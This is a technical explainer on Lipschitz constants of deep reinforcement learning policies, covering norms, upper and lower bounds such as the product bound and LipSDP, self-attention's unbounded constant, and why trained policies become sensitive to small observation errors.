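# Lipschitz constants of deep neural network policies and the fragility of reinforcement learning decisions

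## What is a Lipschitz constant, and what does it say about a policy?

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the constant is 3, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most three times that distance. The idea applies to neural networks because a neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, treats the constant as a basic mathematical description of how sensitive a network is to its input.

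A policy network takes in sensor readings or a screen image and outputs an action, such as a motor torque or a joystick move. A tiny error in the input could produce a very different action.

### Reinforcement learning and its policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the environment (such as a game, or a robot and its surroundings) is in some state, a complete description of the situation. The agent receives an observation of that state, which may be partial or noisy, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent is trained to earn a high total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example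 with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. The value function gives the expected discounted reward from each state onward under a given policy.

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on these concepts, warns that papers often write the symbol for the state where the policy really receives only the observation. For the study of fragile policies that difference is essential. An observation perturbation of size ε is a change of length at most ε in what the policy receives, whether from sensor noise or from an attacker, while the true state stays as it was. A pendulum hangs where it hangs; only the reported angle is off. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded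 Policy Networks*, set up their attacks in this way. The policy gets the false reading, and the physics continues from the true state with whatever action came out. (They write γ for a Lipschitz bound, which has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

Policies differ in what they output, so "a change in the output" can mean several things. A robot controller typically outputs the action itself, as a list of real numbers such as torques. In a game with a few moves, the network may output a score for each move, such as an estimate of the reward to come (a Q-value), and the program plays the move with the highest score. Other policies output a probability distribution and draw the action from it at random. For discrete moves, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For continuous actions, the network usually outputs the mean of a bell curve.

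A Lipschitz constant describes the robot controller's behavior most directly, because the controller's output is its action. In the game, the constant limits how much the scores change, but even a small change in scores can change the action. Scores of 1.00 and 1.01 can swap places after a change of about 0.01, moving the joystick up instead of down. How large an input change the policy can absorb without changing its action depends on both the constant and the margin, which is the gap between the two best scores.

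### Global and local constants

Let x and y be two observations. The Lipschitz constant of π is the smallest number L for which

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every x and y.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The same thing as a ratio:

L = sup ‖π(x) − π(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs with x ≠ y,

where "sup" means the largest value the ratio reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. Some functions have no finite constant. The function x², taken over the whole number line, gets steeper without end. Networks made of linear layers and the usual activation functions do have a finite one, so for them the interesting matter is its size. Computing that size exactly is intractable for large networks in general, and most published figures are bounds or estimates.

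L is the global constant when x and y range over all inputs, including ones the policy will never receive, such as a screen full of static. If x and y have to stay inside a region, typically a small neighbourhood of one observation, the same formula gives a local constant. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define it over any open set of inputs and allow length to be measured differently for inputs and outputs. A local constant can never exceed the global one, and it can be far smaller. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, point out that no single global constant suits every region of the input space, and that forcing it down everywhere can rule out the best policy.

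### Norms and units

The definition doesn't specify how to measure length, and the choice greatly changes the Lipschitz constant. The two common choices are the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry.

If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image changes by 0.01, the change has an ℓ2 size of 1 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.01. Changing a single pixel by 1 also has an ℓ2 size of 1, but its ℓ∞ size is 1, a hundred times larger. In general, with n inputs, the ℓ2 size of a change lies between its ℓ∞ size and √n times its ℓ∞ size. A policy on these images with a Lipschitz constant of 5 when input changes are measured in ℓ2 could therefore have a constant as high as 500 when they are measured in ℓ∞, even though the network is the same.

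In practice, the figures can differ widely between norms. Barbara and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks to play the video game Pong and looked for the smallest gradient-based attack that would make them lose. For the same policies, the average attack size was 19.5 in the ℓ2 norm and 0.38 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Whether 0.38 is large depends on the scale of the pixel values. It is more than a third of the full brightness range if they run from 0 to 1, but less than half of one grey level if they run from 0 to 255. The paper describes the successful attacks on this network as almost imperceptible, which only makes sense on the 0 to 255 scale. The Lipschitz constant also depends on the scale. If a policy's scores can move by up to 2 per grey level, its constant is 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Rescaling the input to run from 0 to 1 raises the constant to 510 without changing the policy's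 behaviour.

Other conventions make comparison harder still. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which named "adversarial examples", Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) scaled pixels from 0 to 1 and reported root-mean-square distortion, which is the ℓ2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixels. Their figure of 0.058 for a small classifier of handwritten digits, on 784-pixel images, corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.6. In work on smooth robot control, the "distance" between two inputs is sometimes just one time step, however much the observation changed. Kwak and Hwang describe this as a temporal Lipschitz constraint. It limits how much the action may change from one step to the next, which is different from limiting how much the action changes in response to a false reading.

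A reader can learn almost nothing from a statement that a policy has a Lipschitz constant of 40 unless it also gives the input norm, the output norm and the units of both.

### The Jacobian as local slope

For a function with one input and one output, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of its graph. With many inputs and outputs, the slope becomes a table called the Jacobian, J, with one row per output and one column per input. Each entry is the derivative of its row's output with respect to its column's input. A very small change v in the observation changes the output by approximately Jv.

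The norm of the Jacobian is the greatest length it can give to a vector of length 1. When inputs and outputs are both measured in the ℓ2 norm, this is the spectral norm, the Jacobian's largest singular value. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) relates this norm to the local and global Lipschitz constants. At a point where the function is differentiable, the local constant in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood equals the norm of the Jacobian there. For a continuously differentiable function, the global constant is the supremum of that norm over all inputs.

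A policy's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure changes in its input. For the two-input policy a = 3x₁ + 4x₂, the Jacobian is the row (3, 4) everywhere. The constant is 5 in the ℓ2 norm, reached by a perturbation along (3, 4), and 7 in the ℓ∞ norm, where both inputs can shift by the full amount at once. In either norm, the constant describes only the worst direction, and other perturbations can have less effect. For example, a shift of +0.04 in x₁ and −0.03 in x₂ leaves the action unchanged, since 3(0.04) − 4(0.03) = 0.

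For image policies, small changes in most independent input directions have no first-order effect on the output. A network that maps 10,000 pixels to six scores has a Jacobian with six rows, so there are at least 9,994 such directions. This partly explains why random noise is so much weaker than a deliberate attack. Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations of about 0.06 (root mean square) that reduced a digit classifier's accuracy to zero. With random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, the classifier still got about half of the digits right.

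Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis handle this with the generalised Jacobian, which at a kink consists of the limits of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points, together with all their weighted averages. They prove that the local Lipschitz constant over a region equals the supremum of the norms of these matrices, so it can still be understood as a maximum slope. However, software can compute the wrong slope at a kink. For example, the function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library returns 2 at x = 0 because it sets the derivative of ReLU there to 0. Jordan and Dimakis also show that the standard calculation avoids such errors for almost every choice of weights, so they are not much of a practical obstacle.

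### Policies that output probabilities

We can measure a softmax policy's sensitivity at its scores or at its probabilities. Nair proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly λ/2 in every ℓp norm (including ℓ2 and ℓ∞), where λ is a factor that multiplies the scores before the conversion. Many earlier papers had assumed a constant of 1 for the standard case λ = 1. If the scores have constant L, the probabilities therefore have a constant of at most λL/2. The slope of softmax is greatest when the policy is undecided, for example when two actions each have a probability near one half. As λ grows, the constant grows without limit and softmax approaches a rule that picks the top score, whose output jumps when a different action takes the top score.

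*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines the Lipschitz constant of a deterministic policy as above, from observation to action. For stochastic policies over continuous actions, it describes a common substitute, which is to limit the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation during training. This gradient is related to the Lipschitz constant but not interchangeable with it. If a one-dimensional action a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and fixed standard deviation σ, the gradient is the slope of μ times (a − μ)/σ². A typical action is about σ away from the mean, so halving σ roughly doubles the gradient, even though the mean action responds to the observation exactly as before.

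### A policy in one line

The smallest useful example is a policy with one input x, one output a, and a single setting k:

a = tanh(kx).

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so the action has a range of 2. The slope of tanh(kx) is k(1 − tanh²(kx)). It is largest at x = 0, where it equals k, so the global Lipschitz constant is k.

If the true reading is −0.005 and the sensor reports +0.005, the error is 0.01. With k = 2, the action moves from −0.01 to +0.01, a change of about 0.02. With k = 200, it moves from −0.76 to +0.76, a change of about 1.52, or about three quarters of the action range. A Lipschitz constant of 200 limits the change to at most 200 × 0.01 = 2. The same error could also occur slightly further from zero, with readings of 0.045 and 0.055.

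| k | Readings | Change in action | Most the constant allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.005 and +0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 200 | −0.005 and +0.005 | 1.52 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.045 and 0.055 | 0.0198 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.045 and 0.055 | 0.00000003 | 2 |

Away from zero, the steep policy has already saturated at +1, so the error makes no practical difference. Its local Lipschitz constant on readings above 0.045 is about 0.00001, which makes it much less sensitive there than the gentle policy, even though its global constant is a hundred times larger.

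Trained policies can look a lot like the steep version. Barbara and colleagues trained an ordinary network to control a motor that swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. The network learned sharp boundaries in the space of angles and speeds, across which the torque flips sign. The motor could apply up to 1 newton-metre in either direction, so a small measurement error near a boundary could almost entirely reverse the push. These sharp switches are optimal when the measurements are exact, they note, so a steep policy is not necessarily a badly trained one.

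### What a large constant permits

We can conclude more from a small L than from a large one. For every observation, a perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most Lε, so if L is small, no attacker can change the output much with a small perturbation.

A large L implies only that, for some pair of inputs, the ratio of output change to input change is close to L. That pair may lie in a region the policy never visits, or sensor noise may almost never move the input in the steep direction. The steep stretch may also be too short to matter. For example, the function 0.001 · sin(200,000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 200, the same as the steep tanh policy, but its output never changes by more than 0.002.

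Szegedy and colleagues stated this limit for deep networks in 2013, after calculating upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of an image classifier's layers. They stressed that large bounds do not automatically mean that adversarial examples exist, whereas small bounds rule them out. Their large bounds were also hard to interpret because an upper bound can lie well above the true constant. For a policy that picks the action with the highest score, a small constant keeps the change in the scores small, but even a small change can alter the choice when two actions are nearly tied.

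## How can the Lipschitz constant of a deep network be bounded or measured?

A network's Lipschitz constant can be bounded from above using only its weights. The network applies a series of simple functions, and multiplying upper bounds on their Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound for the whole network. For example, if h stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and g by at most 5, then applying g after h stretches them by a factor of at most 10.

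### The product of the layers

In a plain network, linear layers alternate with activations. A linear layer maps x to Wx + b. The offset b cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the layer's constant in the ℓ2 norm is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖. ReLU, tanh and most other common activations have a constant of at most 1 and add nothing to the bound. For K linear layers,

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖.

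Szegedy and colleagues proposed this layer-by-layer calculation in 2013. The power method computes each factor quickly. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by WᵀW and rescales it, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. The matrix of a convolutional layer is often too large to write out, but Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, do the same multiplication using the automatic differentiation built into training software.

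The product bound takes little computation, but it can be very loose. For example, W₁ = diag(3, 1) triples the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and W₂ = diag(1, 3) does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But applying both triples each coordinate only once, so the true constant is 3. A ReLU between them doesn't change the constant, since it leaves positive values as they are and never enlarges a difference. With ten such pairs in sequence, the true constant is 3¹⁰, about 59,000, while the product bound is 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, which is too large by a factor of 3¹⁰.

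The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most leaves the activation aligned with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that if these directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction, each activation in a wide network passes on at most about 1/π of the stretch. For five linear layers with four activations between them, the product would be about π⁴, or 97, times too large. Real layers stretch several directions strongly and their directions aren't independent, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

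### Why the exact value is out of reach

A ReLU has slope 0 when its input is negative and 1 when it is positive. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is linear, and with one hidden layer its slope is the norm of W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that records which units are on. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all the on-off patterns that inputs can produce. Twenty hidden units have about a million possible patterns, and a hundred have about 10³⁰.

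Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. They show that a fast algorithm for computing it would also give a fast way to maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can therefore be fast on every network, though brute force can still solve small ones.

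SeqLip is a compromise that splits the network at its activations and looks for the worst pattern at each one separately. It was tested on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, where a grid search over the input space comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product bound | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.47 | 33.04 | 5 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.87 | 134.4 | 19 |
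| 7 | 6.51 | 130.2 | 294.6 | 45 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 | 1,126 |

As depth increases from four to seven layers, the sensitivity found by grid search barely changes, while the product bound grows ninefold. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product bound is 36 million. A faster version of SeqLip gives 5.5 million, but this is not a certified upper bound, because its gradient ascent search may miss the worst patterns.

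### A tighter bound from semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse the layers together. Their method, LipSDP, assumes only that a line drawn between any two points on the activation's graph has a slope within fixed limits, which are 0 and 1 for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. Compare two observations that differ by Δx. Let Δz be the resulting difference in what enters a hidden neuron, and Δh the difference in what comes out. Then Δh has the same sign as Δz, or is zero, and is no larger, so

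Δh · (Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

Multiply this inequality by a weight λ ≥ 0 for each neuron and add them all up, and the sum is still at least zero. In a network with one hidden layer, the output changes by W₂Δh. Suppose we can find a number ρ and weights λ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

for every Δx and every Δh, with Δz = W₁Δx. The right-hand side can't be negative for the real network. It follows that ‖W₂Δh‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², so √ρ is a certified upper bound. Finding the smallest ρ for which some choice of weights works is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can solve to the global optimum.

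The method gets the small example exactly right. With W₁ = diag(3, 1), W₂ = diag(1, 3), ρ = 9, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the condition simplifies to

(3Δx₁ − Δh₁)² + 9(Δx₂ − Δh₂)² ≥ 0,

which always holds. The bound is √9 = 3. The product bound was 9 because it kept only the norm of each layer and discarded the directions, whereas this condition keeps track of which coordinate each layer stretches.

Fazlyab and colleagues also offer a version that takes less compute, with a single weight for each layer. In the example, the best shared weight is λ = 5, which gives ρ = 25 and a bound of 5. With one weight per neuron, their solver took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. They handled a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which reintroduces the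 looseness of the product bound at each split.

The paper's third version, which adds weights that couple pairs of neurons, can give invalid bounds, although the paper describes it as the most accurate. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample in which this version allows an arbitrarily small bound for a network whose output resembles a cosine wave. The versions with one weight per neuron or per layer remain valid.

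Fazlyab and colleagues also argue that their bounds nearly equal the true constant, because the bounds are close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which the paper treats as a lower bound. But for ReLU networks, this norm can exceed the true constant. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its weight matrices, (1, −1)ᵀ and (1, −1), multiply to 2. Their evidence that LipSDP is tighter than rival upper bounds doesn't depend on this comparison. On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, the version of LipSDP with one weight per neuron gave smaller upper bounds than SeqLip.

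Later work has reduced the computation required. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the one large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and helps most in deep networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes these methods as much less scalable than the product of norms. They can easily handle a controller with a few sensor inputs and a few hundred hidden units, but for a large image network the product may be the only practical certificate.

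### Measuring from below

For any two observations, the change in the policy's output divided by the change in its input is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The difficulty is finding a pair for which this ratio is high.

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) estimates the Lipschitz constant by computing the spectral norm of the network's Jacobian at each training input and keeping the largest value. Comparing all pairs of inputs instead gave worse estimates in the paper's tests, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. The Jacobian method can also be slow. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, each Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing all of them takes almost as much computation as training the network. Policies usually have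 far fewer outputs. A policy that scores six joystick moves needs only six backward passes per observation, and the natural sample is the set of observations it receives while acting.

Some papers report the average Jacobian norm. Khromov and Singh warn that the average can be much lower than the maximum, so the average alone can't support a claim about the Lipschitz constant.

For their reinforcement learning policies, Barbara and colleagues search for the worst case directly. They use gradient ascent to maximise

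‖π(x + v) − π(x)‖ / ‖v‖

over observations x in a chosen region and perturbations v of size at most ε. In a ReLU network, gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm would fail, because the norm is constant on each linear piece and gives the search no direction to follow. Using a perturbation of finite size avoids this problem. They divide the result by the certified upper bound to get a measure they call tightness, which is 1 when the two meet.

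A weak search makes a network look smoother than it is. On the ten-layer network in the table, Scaman and Virmaux also used simulated annealing, a randomised search method, and found a sensitivity of only 5.77, about a third of what the grid search found.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the search. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) estimates the sensitivity of robot policies only on observations that could physically occur. The procedure adds noise to the robot's action, simulates one step, and records how the policy responds to the resulting observation. It repeats this 64 times at each of the states where the actions in the training demonstrations vary most. The estimate describes how the policy reacts to small physical changes in its situation. It may badly understate the effect of a faulty sensor or an attacker, since either can produce observations that are physically impossible.

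### How far apart the bounds lie

Khromov and Singh computed both kinds of bound for ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet. The product bound exceeded the largest sampled Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. Even before training, the product bound was around 10²⁷.

One experiment compared the two bounds on a problem small enough to check, a classifier trained on points from three overlapping classes in a two-dimensional square. The lower bound, which is the largest Jacobian norm on the training points, was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. The largest norm among a million points sampled across the square was 144.2, so the lower bound was about 6% below the best available estimate. The classifier was steepest at the boundaries between classes, and the training points lay close to those boundaries.

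That is encouraging for sampling, but a million points cover a square far more densely than they cover the space of all photographs. For a smaller relative of ResNet50, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and blended them into a million new inputs. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. They conclude that the sampled value is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which covers only inputs like the data and their surroundings. This is plausible for classifiers, but they did not test it in reinforcement learning, where the policy's actions determine which observations it receives. A perturbation that changes those actions can therefore lead to observations the sample never covered.

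### Attention and its missing constant

Large language models and a growing number of robot policies use the transformer architecture, which takes in a sequence of vectors called tokens. These may represent words, image patches or past observations. The transformer's central operation, self-attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, using weights computed by a softmax over dot products between tokens.

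Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, where the weights Pᵢⱼ are the softmax over j of a·xᵢ·xⱼ

and a is a learned number. If xᵢ = 0, every dot product is zero and all N tokens get the same weight, 1/N. The slope of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ at that point is a times the variance of the tokens, plus 1/N. With a = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the slope is 67. With 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667. The tokens can be as far apart as we like, so the slope has no upper limit.

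When the inputs are larger, the scores passed to the softmax change faster, because they are products of inputs, and the values being averaged are further apart. The softmax is not the cause, since its Lipschitz constant with respect to the scores is only 1/2.

Attention does have a finite constant when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice because real inputs have limits, such as the brightness range of a pixel. The constant then depends on how large the inputs may be, which Kim and colleagues see as a drawback. They propose replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance between tokens. With this change and some restrictions on the weights, attention has a finite constant for inputs of any size. Their ℓ2 bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as √N log N.

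A finite bound may still be far too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the attention and other components of a 145-million-parameter language model and limited its weights throughout training. They measured a change by the largest root-mean-square change in any token. With a certified bound of 10, the model reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant is probably much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with this bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the constrained model was operating far from the worst case the bound allows.

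*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer with a proven Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to a single token, the query, while the rest of the input stays fixed. If a policy received its latest reading as the query and earlier readings as the rest of the input, the bound of 1 would apply only to errors in the latest reading. A different constant, which is finite but need not be 1, would bound the effect of errors in the earlier readings.

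### Robot policies and the two kinds of evidence

*STEP* (2026) reports both an upper bound and an estimate of the Lipschitz constant for a diffusion policy, a robot controller that produces its actions by removing noise step by step from a random start. The upper bound, from spectral norms, is large, and the estimate, from gradient norms, is smaller. The paper calls the estimate tighter and says it better reflects behaviour during use. It may well reflect that behaviour better, but a maximum over sampled gradients approaches the constant from below, so it can't replace the upper bound in a proof.

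The same gap appears in *RobustVLA* (2025), which trains vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method penalises large Jacobians during training, whereas its stability theorem assumes a Lipschitz bound on the policy. Small Jacobians at the training observations make such a bound more plausible but don't prove that it holds elsewhere.

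Certifying that a policy is robust requires an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and showing that it is sensitive requires a lower bound. For example, if a motor's torque must not change by more than 0.1 when a sensor is off by 0.01, the constant must be at most 10 over the relevant observations.

| Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|
| Certified upper bound of 8 | The torque changes by at most 0.08, so the policy meets the requirement |
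| Certified upper bound of 10⁷ | Nothing either way |
| Largest ratio found is 8 | Nothing certain, since an untested pair may have a higher ratio |
| Two observations 0.01 apart give torques 0.25 apart | The policy fails the requirement, and anyone can rerun the pair to check |

A Jacobian norm of 25 at some observation would be weaker evidence than that last pair, because the output may change that quickly only over a distance much shorter than 0.01.

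## Why do deep policies often have large local Lipschitz constants?

Most deep networks become more sensitive to their inputs as they train, and reinforcement learning adds further causes of sensitivity. Researchers have directly measured the growth of the Lipschitz constant in image classifiers, but many explanations for policies rely on argument or on measurements of related quantities.

### Weights grow and layers multiply

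Khromov and Singh trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits, and tracked a lower and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The lower bound was the largest sampled Jacobian norm, and the upper bound was the product bound. Both grew to many times their values before training.

| Width of hidden layers | Growth of lower bound | Growth of upper bound |
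|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 times | 66 times |
| 65,536 | 40 times | 10 times |

The product bound grew because the weight matrices came to stretch vectors more during training. In the wider network, the lower bound grew four times as much as the product. The network must therefore have come to reach a larger share of the stretch that the product allows, for example because the directions that successive layers stretch most became better aligned. The Lipschitz constant also grew in ResNet50 and in a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet.

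Part of the growth comes from the loss function. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its scores by 2 still lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. This can't be the whole explanation, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which doesn't keep falling as the scores grow. They also derive an upper bound on the constant that rises in proportion to the number of training steps, the learning rate and the largest gradient, but this doesn't show that the constant must grow.

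Depth compounds the effect. If training raises the norm of each of ten layers by half, the product of their norms rises by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

All of these measurements come from supervised learning, where a fixed dataset supplies the correct answers. Khromov and Singh left reinforcement learning for future work.

### Boundaries, noisy labels and network size

A policy can be steep wherever the best action changes, because nearby inputs there have different best actions. For example, a controller that outputs a torque of −1 at one reading and +1 at a reading 0.01 away has a Lipschitz constant of at least 200. Classifiers are similarly steep at the boundaries between classes, where inputs with different labels lie close together.

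Wrong labels create more of these close pairs. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The lower bound rose with the amount of shuffling until the network could no longer fit the labels, and then it fell. They explain the fall with an extreme case in which every label is +1 or −1 at random. A network too small to memorise the labels does best by predicting 0 everywhere, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of 0. Very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

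Network size has a similar effect even with correct labels. When Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of images, the Lipschitz constant rose until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training data, a size called the interpolation threshold. Beyond that width, it fell. The error on new images followed the same curve, a pattern known as double descent. The usual explanation is that a network at the threshold can fit the data in very few ways, whereas a larger one can fit the same data with a smoother function.

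In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found the same peak in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, with up to 20% of the training labels randomised. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root-mean-square Jacobian norm over the training data, which can be well below the maximum. However, the product bound for their convolutional and residual networks also peaked near the threshold.

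It is unclear how the double-descent results apply to policies, so we can't infer from them whether a wider policy network would be smoother. An agent collects new data as it learns, and its training targets change too, which leaves no fixed dataset to define an interpolation threshold.

### When the best policy switches abruptly

Sometimes the task itself favours a steep policy. Suppose the action a must lie between −1 and 1, and that the value of taking it after observing x is

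Q(x, a) = 0.1xa − ½ca²,

where c is the cost of effort. The best action is 0.1x/c, cut off at −1 and 1. With c = 0.1 its slope is 1, and with c = 0.001 its slope is 100. If effort is free, the best action is +1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x, and no finite Lipschitz constant describes the jump between them. Control engineers call this bang-bang control. A neural network can only approximate the jump, and a closer approximation has a steeper slope. The pendulum controller that Barbara and colleagues trained, with its sharp switches between opposite torques, fits this pattern.

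Trained agents often seem to prefer actions at the edges of the allowed range. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) investigated why. They replaced the usual bell-curve policy with one that could choose only the two extremes of each action dimension, and it matched the state of the art on several continuous-control benchmarks. They note that real robots differ because energy and maintenance costs affect the choice of controller. In the formula above, those costs would make c larger and the best policy less steep.

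These experiments show that extreme actions work well, but they don't measure the slope of the policy. A policy that always runs a motor at full power has a slope of zero. A policy that uses only extreme actions is steep only where it switches from one extreme to the other.

Games with discrete moves can have similar jumps in value. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) point out that in Pong, the same move may lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle but make no difference a moment earlier. Two almost identical screens can therefore have very different Q-values. This argument is about the true Q-values, which they did not compute.

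The best policy may be steep even when a much smoother one would do nearly as well. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) proves that if an environment's rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the state, then for any shortfall δ, some policy comes within δ of the best possible reward and has a Lipschitz constant of at most a multiple of L_Q/δ, where L_Q depends on how smooth the environment is.

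In a softmax policy, the trade-off comes from the factor λ that multiplies the scores. With n actions, the policy's expected score is at most log(n)/λ below the top action's score. Suppose there are two actions and the scores have a Lipschitz constant of L = 10. Then λ ≈ 7 is enough to keep the loss in expected score within 0.1, and Nair's limit of λL/2 on the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities is about 35. Keeping the loss within 0.01 raises λ to about 70 and the limit to about 350. These constants limit how fast the probabilities change, but the sampled action can still differ from one draw to the next.

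The theorem provides no guarantee for a game like Pong, where a tiny difference in the paddle's position can determine whether it returns the ball.

### Errors in the value estimate

Many methods for continuous control train two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to output the action with the highest estimate. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, argue that errors in the critic's estimates make the actor prone to extreme outputs. They give this as a reason for smoothing policies, but they don't measure how much of the policy's steepness these errors cause.

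For example, in the formula above with c = 0.1, the best action is x. Suppose the critic's estimate includes an error of 0.01 · a · sin(100x). The estimate is never wrong by more than 0.01, but the action that maximises it becomes x + 0.1 sin(100x), whose slope at x = 0 is 11 instead of 1. A small error can have a steep slope, and dividing by c multiplies that slope by ten in the policy. Errors distort the policy most where the action hardly affects the value, because a slight change in the estimate can then move the maximum a long way.

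Critics can learn such errors from their own predictions. Most of these methods use bootstrapping, in which the critic's training target for a state is the reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state. Early in training, the estimates are close to random, so the targets contain noise unrelated to the task.

Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, measured what happens when a critic fits this noise. They trained agents on the same 15,000 transitions from a simulated running task, recorded as images. They shifted each image by a small random amount when training one agent's critic and left the images unchanged for another.

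| | Shifted images | Unchanged images |
|---|---|---|
| Final critic loss | 0.021 | 0.0021 |
| Reward earned by the resulting policy | 86.5 | 9.2 |

Without the shifts, the critic's predictions matched its own targets almost perfectly throughout training but corresponded much less well to the rewards that followed. The encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, was on average 2.85 times more sensitive to its input than with them. Cetin and colleagues measured sensitivity with the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

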